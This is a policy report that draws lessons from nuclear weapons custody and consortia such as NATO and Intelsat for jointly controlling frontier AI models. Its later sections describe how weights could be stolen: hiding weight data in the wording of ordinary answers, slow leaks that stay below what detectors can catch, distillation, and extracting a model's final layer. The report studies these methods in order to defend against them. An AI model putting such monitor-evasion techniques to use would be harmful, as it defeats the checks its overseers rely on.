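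Members of Congress had already complained about these arrangements. According to *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, a 1965 newspaper report, officials had led them to expect that the warheads would stay under a separate American lock and key until an attack. In late 1960 several members visited more than 15 installations in eight countries. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) then wrote to President Kennedy, warning of unauthorized use under a "fictional" custody system.

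Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them. According to Gizmodo, he later recalled telling an American guard to shoot at the bombs if the guard feared someone would misuse them. The story is well known, but Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos* warns that its details are hazy. The 1962 inspection is better evidence because the observer recorded it at the time.

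The warnings stopped the programme only briefly. *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962) records that on 1 May, a week after the inspection ended, officials told the committee that Kennedy had decided to resume sending nuclear weapons to allied forces. Military planners had a practical reason for accepting weak custody. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints a history by the National Security Archive, explains that officials thought they had to fit warheads to allied aircraft and missiles so that the weapons would be widely dispersed and ready quickly.

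### Coded locks

Agnew suggested an electronic lock controlled by the Americans. Such locks became known as permissive action links. According to War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, the warhead will not arm until someone enters the correct code. American consent could then depend on a code held far from the base, instead of on an officer with one of two physical keys, whom an allied crew could overpower.

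A lock does not prevent anyone from stealing the weapon. According to OpEdNews, an American official named Pender raised this objection during the early debate, though he accepted that a lock would probably remove the main motive for seizing a weapon. The State Department observer made a similar point about replacing the American's Jupiter launch key with a combination lock. Once the American was out of the way, a determined crew could eventually reach the wiring and launch the missile, but this would take longer. The delay could give friendly troops time to recover the weapon before anyone used it, for example if the lock held for ten hours and the troops needed six to reach the base.

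Military commanders worried that troops might never receive the codes to unlock their weapons if an attack destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. At the committee's closed hearing in September 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that his forces could be "disarmed in effect" by a device introduced too quickly. The committee shared some of this concern. It wanted locks on weapons that allies might seize, but thought that locks on weapons aboard American ships could cause needless delay.

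The locks spread slowly. The Thors left Britain in 1963 without them, and the Jupiters left Italy and Turkey that April as part of the secret deal that helped end the Cuban crisis, according to the National Security Archive (2023). In 1974 the US Defense Secretary found that some short-range weapons still had no coded locks. A lock protects a weapon only if the code is secret. A former launch officer claimed that for years the Minuteman missile code was eight zeros, which the Air Force disputes.

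### Always and never

Lemnitzer and the committee were arguing about what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. Leaders want a nuclear weapon to work every time they properly order its use, and never otherwise. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019) explains that deterrence is thought to depend on the ability to launch even after a surprise attack, while political control requires safeguards against accidents and unauthorized use. Adding a key or a lock makes accidental or unauthorized use less likely, but it also adds a way for a proper order to fail. Any threshold can lead to wrongful approval or wrongful blocking, but with nuclear weapons either error could be catastrophic.

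Leaders can make a launch more certain by letting lower-ranking commanders use nuclear weapons if communications fail. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command systems, argues that delegating this power early in a crisis makes escalation more likely. Scholars have added little since the early 1990s to the theory of how states control their nuclear weapons. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) found that frameworks by Feaver and Scott Sagan from just after the Cold War were still the most direct attempts to explain it.

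War on the Rocks distinguishes the authority to use a nuclear weapon from the ability to use it. In most nuclear states, only very senior leaders may order a launch, but people much lower in rank can carry one out. A two-person rule divides that ability among several people, which makes a launch without orders less likely. It does not restrain a leader who gives a reckless but lawful order.

The American system for launching Minuteman missiles from underground silos adds a second threshold. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres, with two officers on duty in each centre. Both officers in a centre must act together to send a launch command, and a prompt launch requires commands from two centres. The four officers who agree must therefore be the full crews of two centres. Only 10 groups of four meet that condition, compared with 210 if any four of the ten officers could launch.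 The Minuteman rule also makes a prompt launch easier to block, because four officers in four different centres can prevent it by refusing, whereas seven would have to refuse if any four could launch.

A war might destroy four of the five centres, so the designers allowed one centre to launch the missiles alone. Its command starts a timer, and the missiles launch when the timer runs out unless another centre cancels. The number of people needed can therefore fall from four to two if no other centre responds. This gives an enemy a reason to cut keyholders off, but the designers accepted that risk so that the missiles could still be launched after an attack.

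### The Multilateral Force and NATO today

In the early 1960s American officials proposed that NATO members jointly own a nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force. It would have had 25 surface ships, each with a crew from several countries, carrying a total of 200 Polaris missiles. One aim was to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions without giving it weapons of its own. The United States intended to keep a veto over any launch, and other members could have expected one too.

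Critics doubted that such a fleet would ever fire. If eight governments each had a veto and an independent 90% chance of approving a necessary launch, all eight would approve only 43% of the time. In a real war their decisions would not be independent. An attack on one member might unite them, but a government whose cities were still intact would have a strong reason to refuse, and the Soviet Union could have blocked a launch by frightening just one government into refusing.

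Removing the vetoes would have made the threat more believable, but then allies might have drawn the United States into a nuclear war against its will. If the American veto stayed, the allies would be paying for missiles that Washington could refuse to fire, as it could with its own. The Johnson administration stopped pressing for the fleet at the end of 1964, and it was never built.

NATO kept its older arrangement of American bombs and allied aircraft. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in NATO Europe during the Cold War, but only a few hundred remained by 2015, according to the National Security Archive's *Are the British More Open about Nuclear History than the U.S.?* (2015). American personnel now hold the bombs in peacetime, and several allies keep aircraft and pilots ready to deliver them. NATO's stated procedure requires approval from its Nuclear Planning Group, where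 member governments discuss nuclear policy, and authorization from the American president and the British prime minister. A host country can refuse to fly the mission, but the United States could then send its own aircraft, so the host can veto only its own part in an attack.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The experience with Thor and Jupiter is most useful for AI as a lesson about physical custody. A keyholder who approves the use of encrypted weights in another country's data centre is in a similar position to the American officer at a Jupiter site, because the host controls the gate, the machines and most of the staff. Pressure to be ready could also weaken the controls, as it did with Thor. Britain wanted the Thor warheads fitted because it could not wait a day for them, and an AI company with millions of customers will want decrypted weights on many machines at all times.

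AI models are much harder to control than warheads because they can be copied. Italy and Turkey could not use the Jupiter warheads once the United States had removed them, but members of an AI consortium could hand back a model and secretly keep a copy. A coded lock on a warhead may need to hold only until troops recover the warhead. Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen weights, so their encryption may have to hold for years, until the model is no longer worth stealing. Good encryption can probably hold that long if the thieves don't also obtain the keys.

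A missile launch is a single decision, but an AI model may run for months and do many things that its keyholders did not consider when they approved it. Their approval should therefore expire and need renewal. Keyholders can also withdraw consent after seeing how the model behaves, which the officers at Thor sites could not do after launching a missile.

Allied crews could not easily retarget a Jupiter missile, because the specialists who did the calculations worked elsewhere. Many engineers can fine-tune an AI model, by contrast, so keyholders would have to approve each new version as well as each period of use.

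Finally, "always" matters less for most decisions about AI. If an unreachable keyholder delays a model's release by a week, the company may lose money, but an enemy does not gain a chance to attack with impunity. One exception is the decision to run a model that defends a power grid against hackers, because blocking it could do serious harm. Another is the decision to shut down a dangerous model, which one keyholder should usually be able to make alone.

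## Consortia and vetoes among companies and states

NATO's shared weapons remained American property, and the host countries' influence came mostly from controlling the bases. In a consortium, the members would own an AI project together and vote on what it does. Most proposals for an AI consortium describe the membership in more detail than the voting, so this section begins with an older consortium whose voting rules were exact.

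### How Intelsat divided its votes

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries founded Intelsat to own and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how they divided the votes. Each member's share depended on its expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5%.

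The United States could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. For fourteen important kinds of decision, it also needed 12.5% of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. The Europeans held the remaining 31.4% and could block these decisions if they voted together. But on some matters, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly that share, so a united Europe could delay these decisions for 60 days but could not stop them.

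An AI consortium could use the same rule to keep one bloc from holding up its budget. The rule would be a poor one for releasing a model's weights, because a keyholder who thinks the release is dangerous gains little from delaying it by 60 days.

Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. The rules may have encouraged them to compromise, or the smaller members may have seen no point in voting against a country that usually had enough votes to win.

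The American majority ended in 1973, when permanent agreements capped the US share at 40%. By 1979, Intelsat had also taken over its own management from COMSAT, a private company that the US government had set up. American negotiators had expected their technical lead and influence to shrink, so they accepted a weaker position later in return for control over early choices, such as the type of satellite. Forethought points out that a country whose lead in AI was growing might refuse that bargain.

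The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows how partners may be treated if they contribute without a vote. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Britain and Canada handed over research and some scientists. The United States excluded both countries from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Several spies also leaked the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important, though others were American. Each new partner adds people who could leak secrets, and voting rights cannot undo a leak.

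### Who would vote, and on what

Proposals for AI differ in how many projects they would allow. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that one facility do all the world's advanced AI development. Belfield proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments, led by the United States. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modeled on Intelsat to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) opposes a single dominant project and suggests that rival states jointly hold off-switches.

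| Proposal | Who decides | What the members could stop | Who holds the machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | Large training runs outside the project | One facility in a neutral country, such as Singapore |
| Belfield | The US government, after consulting allies and companies | Nothing directly, but they could withdraw | The United States |
| Forethought | Member countries, with 52% of votes for the United States | Deployment, release of weights and changes to the limits on a model's values | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries |
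| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Not specified | Threatening projects in other states | Each state holds its own |

Under the MAGIC proposal, governments would order cloud companies to prevent training runs above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Belfield estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4 (2023). Only the MAGIC facility could legally do larger runs, so a veto there would be far more powerful than a veto over one company. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would have one. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would let work proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. If all the leaders had to agree, any one of them could halt advanced AI development everywhere, but if most were enough, the facility might go ahead over China's or America's objection.

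Belfield expects the allies not to get any votes. He thinks that unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by funding would all risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The allies would instead rely on persuasion and the threat to leave. That threat could be serious, because companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan dominate much of the chip supply chain. The project would also have to decide on a larger computing cluster every one to two years, which would give the allies regular chances to withhold money or equipment. The threat to leave would give them much less influence over the use of a model already trained on machines in the United States than over the next training run.

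### A two-thirds rule that one country might meet alone

The 2026 proposal from Forethought is the most detailed of the four, although Forethought describes it as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Countries that respected the project's limits on training would share 10%, and companies and other countries could buy the remaining 23%.

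Ordinary decisions would take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights, setting limits on its constitution and amending the treaty, would take two-thirds of the votes. Approving a particular training run is not listed as a major decision, so an ally that feared a system would become dangerous during training could influence the run only through the project's general safety policy, which would also need a two-thirds vote.

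If every share counts towards the total, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to pass a major decision, which is nearly everything the other founders own. But companies would not get votes. If only voting shares count and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States has 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass major decisions alone.

The proposal's summary also requires at least two-thirds of the founding members to agree to a major decision, which would prevent this because any four of the nine could block it. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out this requirement, so the allies' veto could depend on how many shares companies buy.

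The founders would have technical safeguards as well as votes. If feasible, the project would encrypt its weights and distribute parts of them among the nine founders, six of whom would be needed to decrypt them. Leaders of all nine countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, in case the United States tried to seize the facilities.

If each country could use the switches alone, mistakes would be common. Suppose that in a false alarm each of the nine founders has an independent 2% chance of wrongly shutting the project down. The chance that at least one does so is 17%, but the chance that at least three do is only 0.06%. If each founder also has a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency, at least three will recognise it 99.6% of the time. A three-of-nine switch would therefore be much less prone to error than a one-of-nine switch and nearly as reliable in an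 emergency, provided that the founders do not all depend on the same source of information.

### Off-switches instead of sabotage

According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, states already have a crude veto over one another's AI projects. If one state seemed close to a system that could dominate or endanger the others, its rivals could corrupt its training data, hack its cooling systems or, in the worst case, bomb its data centres. Any one rival could do this alone, so the threshold for a veto is one state. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction and expects it to deter states from racing for a monopoly.

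This strategy presents joint off-switches as the multilateral form of sabotage but does not specify who would hold them or how many holders would have to agree. Chips that need regular licences would be one way to build them. An off-switch would do less damage than a cyberattack and leave less doubt about who had acted. It could also require several states to agree.

A high threshold might fail in a crisis, though. If three states must agree to use the switch and only one is alarmed, that state can still resort to sabotage. To avoid this, states would have to set the threshold low enough that an alarmed rival has a fair chance of getting the votes.

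### What can stop a frontier company today

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, the accord describes four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its own models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor tests both, and a committee of independent directors makes sure that any problems found are fixed.

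The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It sets no standards for the auditors' independence, does not specify who will choose them, and does not require anyone to publish their reports. The directors' committee comes closest to holding a veto, because directors can have real authority over managers. But the accord does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, so the committee could read the report and still let the release go ahead. The committee would be a keyholder if the company could not release a model until the committee had voted to allow it.

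The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit cannot block anything either. Under Amodei's proposal, as described by the American law firm Holland & Knight, evaluators from an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models, would check that the company follows its safety rules, assess its models and report incidents as they happen. Amodei compares them to the federal supervisors who work inside large American banks, but those supervisors are backed by a government agency that can give the bank orders. Evaluators would still be valuable to a consortium because they could give keyholders information that did not come from the company's managers.

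*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic not to provide two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

The government needed no special chips or divided keys to do this, since Anthropic obeyed the order. But only one state had this power. Users in other countries lost access without their governments having any say, and those governments could not have ordered the same thing against Washington's wishes. Rasser also complains that the United States has no standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models, so it falls back on blunt measures such as emergency export controls.

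### Why competitors may not be allowed a veto

If five AI companies agreed to release a new model only if three of them approved, the agreement might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever their purpose, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

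A court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, and a good safety reason would then probably not make it lawful. A veto over individual releases seems even harder to defend, because it would let a company delay a rival's product that threatened its own sales. The firm suggests that a court would treat companies quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Such an agreement carries less legal risk but contains no veto.

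Amodei suggests that companies in democratic countries coordinate through agreed checkpoints. A model able to break into software unaided at a certain success rate, for instance, would need specified safety certifications before further development or deployment. Companies might also limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. Amodei accepts that some of this coordination would need the government to mediate or to waive antitrust rules.

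Holland & Knight says that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, the main candidate among existing antitrust exemptions, offers only partial protection, and that companies may need Congress to create a new safe harbour. Any such law should be narrow, because established developers would have commercial reasons to block a newcomer. The law could require them to name a specific danger and publish the test results behind each refusal.

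Another approach is to give the veto to someone who does not compete with the companies. Amodei's first step, admitting evaluators, requires no coordination between competitors. A company could go further and promise its evaluators not to release a model without their approval. If each company made that promise separately, antitrust law would probably be less of an obstacle, although a court might still object if the companies had planned their promises together.

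### Whether votes disperse power

MAGIC and the Intelsat-based project would each try to make one organisation the only developer of the most advanced AI. Anyone who captured that organisation would face no competitor of similar strength. Forethought lists concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of its own proposal compared with well-regulated private companies, and as one of its main reasons for hesitating over it.

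It replies that a coalition is harder to capture than a country. Each member fears the others and will demand checks on them. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so it is unlikely that most of a coalition's leaders do.

This argument works best when every leader has an equal vote. If one country has 52% of the vote, its leader can make all the ordinary decisions alone. The argument is therefore weak for ordinary decisions, but convincing for major ones if the treaty still requires the founders' separate approval. A leader with bad intentions would try to present as many decisions as possible as ordinary.

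In Belfield's judgement, an allied partnership would be the least prone to misuse, followed by a private project and then a national one. He ranks the partnership first partly because it would have several decision-makers, but he also expects the US government to make the final decisions, which removes much of that advantage. The remaining advantage is outside scrutiny, because allies and investors would want evidence before they paid, and a leader could not easily persuade them all to join a surprise attack in secret. The Manhattan Project faced no such scrutiny, since the government hid its funding from Congress, the Cabinet and the Vice President. Scrutiny helps only if the allies object to what they see and are still able to leave.

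Voting rights also don't protect countries that have no vote. The nine founding countries in the Intelsat-based plan have less than a tenth of the world's population, and Forethought admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most people. Other countries would receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but they would have no way to enforce that promise.

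China could join as an ordinary member. Even if it bought all the shares on sale, it would have about 24% of the votes, including its part of the 10% reserved for law-abiding countries. That is too few to block a major decision, which takes more than a third. China might reasonably see such a project as an American one with partners. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that China would not wait quietly for an American project to reach superintelligence, and a few seats for American allies might not change its mind.

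The members' votes might also give them little control over the people who do the work. The Intelsat-based project would hire one or more AI companies to develop its models, and those companies' engineers would run the training, write the tests and explain the results to the governments. Intelsat's members had a similar arrangement with COMSAT and took 15 years to bring management into their own organisation.

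## Copying, distilling or retraining the model to escape joint control

A consortium member that loses a vote may try to get the model's abilities without the others' approval. It could copy the weights, train a new model on the old one's answers, work out the weights from those answers, or train a comparable model from scratch. Copying costs almost nothing once a member has access to the weights, while training from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Joint keys protect against copying but have little effect on the other three methods.

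### Copying the weights

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can send that in about 13 minutes, which leaves almost no time to notice and intervene. At 1 megabyte a second, it takes 11.6 days. Limiting the rate of outgoing data can't rule out a theft over the network, but it gives security staff time to detect one. It doesn't protect against someone with physical access to the machines, who could copy the weights onto a pocket-sized drive.

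The limit on outgoing data has to cover the whole site as well as each machine. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a thief who compromises 10,000 servers and sends a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. Each server then sends only 100 megabytes, which takes 100 seconds at 1 megabyte a second. A thief might also settle for a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size, as RAND warned. Sending that copy would take 28 hours under a site-wide limit of 1 megabyte a second.

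A limit of 1 megabyte a second on outgoing data allows 86 gigabytes a day. That might be enough for a model that a few researchers use, but it would be too low for a popular commercial service, which has to send customers their answers. According to Rinberg and colleagues, hundreds of gigabytes often flow in and out of a provider's data centres each day. If the limit is higher, a thief who controls the machine running the model can hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers.

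Rinberg and colleagues look for stolen weights hidden in a model's answers by repeating the calculation that produced them. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens, so tampering shows up as a mismatch. Untampered answers contain some mismatches too, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and a thief can hide data among these. In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, the method cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Checking an existing answer is typically three to ten times as fast as writing it, so checking every answer would add roughly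 10% to 33% to the machine time.

The method was harder to use as an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) set it to go off at the first token it classed as dangerous, because the original design did not specify how to combine evidence over time. On four models, it missed every attack by a thief who did not know the seed and raised a false alarm on every matching sample of honest traffic.

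Their own test adds up weak evidence from many answers. The score starts at one, rises when an answer contains more suspicious mismatches than honest traffic normally would, and falls otherwise. The test raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. This keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%, as long as the service keeps behaving as it did during calibration. The test caught every attack by a thief without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms on honest traffic. When the thief knew the seed, the test caught all attacks that hid 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token.

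At that undetected rate, sending a terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service that produced 250 billion tokens a day, or roughly a terabyte of text, would take nearly three years to leak the whole model and three and a half months to leak a copy a tenth of the size, and by then the model might not be worth stealing.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that slow leaks can still reveal small secrets, and leaking a typical 256-bit decryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the length in their tests. Under threshold encryption, a thief who already had the encrypted file would need only the data key, which the enclave holds while the model runs. The keyholders should therefore restrict access to the encrypted file too, even though nobody can read it without the key.

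These checks are also harder under joint control because the model's host may be the suspect. A different keyholder would have to run the trusted computer and protect the copy of the weights on it.

### Publishing a copy

A thief may keep a stolen copy of the weights secret for years. If the thief publishes it instead, the consortium will know within hours, but that may be too late to contain it. If 1,000 people have already downloaded the weights, the consortium would have to find every one of their copies.

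Anyone who downloads the model can also change it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that fine-tuning can remove safeguards at little cost, and that users can also weaken them by accident without standard tests detecting it. Licence terms are a poor substitute for control of the weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its downloadable models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them.

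A consortium could still deter its members from publishing the model. If each keyholder's copy differed slightly, investigators could trace a leak, and the consortium could use the treaty to cut the culprit off from future models or chips. This threat would deter a company that depends on the consortium more than it would a disgruntled engineer or a state that had already decided to leave.

Control of chips offers only weak protection once a copy is loose, because the model may run on just a few.

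### Training on another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of a capable model, the teacher, so a developer can do it without access to the teacher's weights. For each token the teacher wrote, the training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make that token more likely. The student learns from worked examples, so it does not have to find good solutions by trial and error as the teacher did. The teacher can also write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts.

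AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes a larger case that Anthropic later reported to the US Senate. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives the scale of that campaign.

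| Accused | Accuser | Reported scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts, April to June 2026 |
| People linked to Moonshot | OpenAI | The core of a campaign since July 2026 involving more than 15,000 users |

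Other accusations are less specific. Google complained in February that a campaign had used more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model, according to Computer Weekly. OpenAI told a congressional committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The News International. On 8 September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

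China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.

Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and other request data, in some cases to individual researchers, but nobody has published logs that would let others check. The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, and American AI companies are themselves accused of taking other people's data. A later claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their newest models on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, rests largely on anonymous sources. It seems fairly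 safe to conclude that large-scale collection took place, but how much it improved the resulting models is much less certain.

### How much a distilled model gains

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation might let a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power. That reduction probably isn't enough to make up for having only a tenth of the leaders' computing power. The evidence for the estimate is patchy. For example, the open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method.

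Distillation requires a modest amount of data. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 model with about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. At $10 per million tokens, 100 billion would cost $1 million. They would take up about 400 gigabytes, less than half the size of a 1-terabyte model. The buyer could also spread them over months of ordinary traffic, so a limit on outgoing data designed to stop someone from copying the weights would not stop distillation.

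Smaller student models lose more capability. R1 uses 37 billion of its weights at a time and scored 80% on a mathematics competition and 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A student with 32 billion weights scored 73% and 62%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored 29% and 34%. Epoch AI says distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers had in mind but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a student probably also needs extensive practice of its own, which requires more computing power.

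Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation contributed at most a small amount to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits ordinary improvements in data, algorithms and scale. But Anthropic thinks that the rapid progress of the companies it accused of distillation in February, including Moonshot, depended significantly on abilities taken from American models. If Interconnects is right, a consortium that stopped all distillation would gain less time than Anthropic's account suggests.

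Students also do not reliably inherit the teacher's restrictions. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests, and these don't pass to a new model. Others, such as a tendency to refuse help with weapons, come from the teacher's training. The student learns that tendency only if the collected answers include refusals and its developer keeps them. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack such protections. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, warned in a memo that foreign companies can deliberately remove them, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

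A developer that distills a model can give the new model the developer's values instead of the teacher's. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write politically acceptable alternatives to sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects. Even if a consortium requires every member's approval to change its model's values, someone else could still produce a version with different values.

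### Detecting and limiting distillation

Distillation leaves traces because collecting the training data takes a great many similar requests. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. That speed suggests that any lead a developer has over distillers begins to shrink on the day of release.

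Detection can considerably reduce the data distillers collect. IBTimes UK reports Anthropic's early estimate that new safeguards had cut it by 90% to 99%. That estimate comes from the company selling the model. Applied to 100 billion tokens, a 90% cut would leave 10 billion, still more than developers needed to distil R1, and a 99% cut would leave 1 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also bought records of conversations from legitimate users. A company can ban an account that sends suspicious requests, but it has much less control over what legitimate users do with the answers they receive.

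Distillation is harder to prevent in a consortium, because its members have a right to use the model. A member government could ask millions of questions from its own offices without using false accounts. The keyholders would have to set a quota for each member and look for patterns in its use, but some members would refuse to let the others see their questions. The keyholders could also delay public release of the most capable models. That would protect the models better than any filter, but it would sacrifice the benefits that made the project worth joining.

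### Recovering the weights from the answers

Distillation produces a new model that behaves somewhat like the old one. Recovering the old model's weights is much harder, though researchers have done it for a small part of several commercial models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used ordinary paid access to recover the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. The recovered weights were equivalent to the originals but not necessarily identical.

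The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token, so it is unusually exposed to anyone who can study those scores. But it is a small part of a large model. In a model with a trillion weights, 16,000 internal numbers at that point and 200,000 possible tokens, the layer would contain 3.2 billion weights, or 0.3% of the total. A thief who copied it would learn something about the model's design but could not run the model.

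A model's behaviour is easier to imitate when its task is narrow. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes how researchers copied commercial embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. They used outputs from OpenAI and Cohere to train existing public models to give similar results, at low cost. The copies had their own weights, and making them required no knowledge of the originals' internal structure.

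For joint control, extraction currently matters most to a keyholder that has most of a split model and wants to rebuild the rest. An outsider who wants a frontier model's abilities would do much better to distil it. Developers can reduce the risk of extraction by revealing less numerical detail with each answer. Carlini and colleagues discuss several defences and how future work might extend the attack. A cheap method that recovered every layer would defeat threshold encryption, since a thief could reconstruct the weights without obtaining a file or a key.

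### Training a comparable model from scratch

A developer that trains its own model needs nothing from the consortium. Its main obstacle is cost, which falls as algorithms and data improve and chips get cheaper. Nobody knows exactly how fast the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, and a modest difference in the rate soon has a large effect. The table shows how the cost of a training run that takes $1 billion today would change.

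| Years from now | Cost if it falls threefold a year | Cost if it falls sixfold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $5 million |

The cost of matching the model would fall to $10 million in a little over four years at the slower rate, or about two and a half at the faster rate. By then the leading models would be more capable than the newcomer's, but the newcomer's model would still be dangerous if today's best model already is.

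The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. A former consortium member would already know what works, so it could probably catch up faster and for less money than an outsider, which would have to repeat many of the experiments. An outsider might gain a similar advantage by hiring a few of the project's engineers.

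Ideas spread even without defectors. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several competitors produced their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much for R1 as OpenAI did for o1, although its figure for o1 is little more than a guess. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. In both cases, knowing the result was possible probably encouraged others to put serious effort into it.

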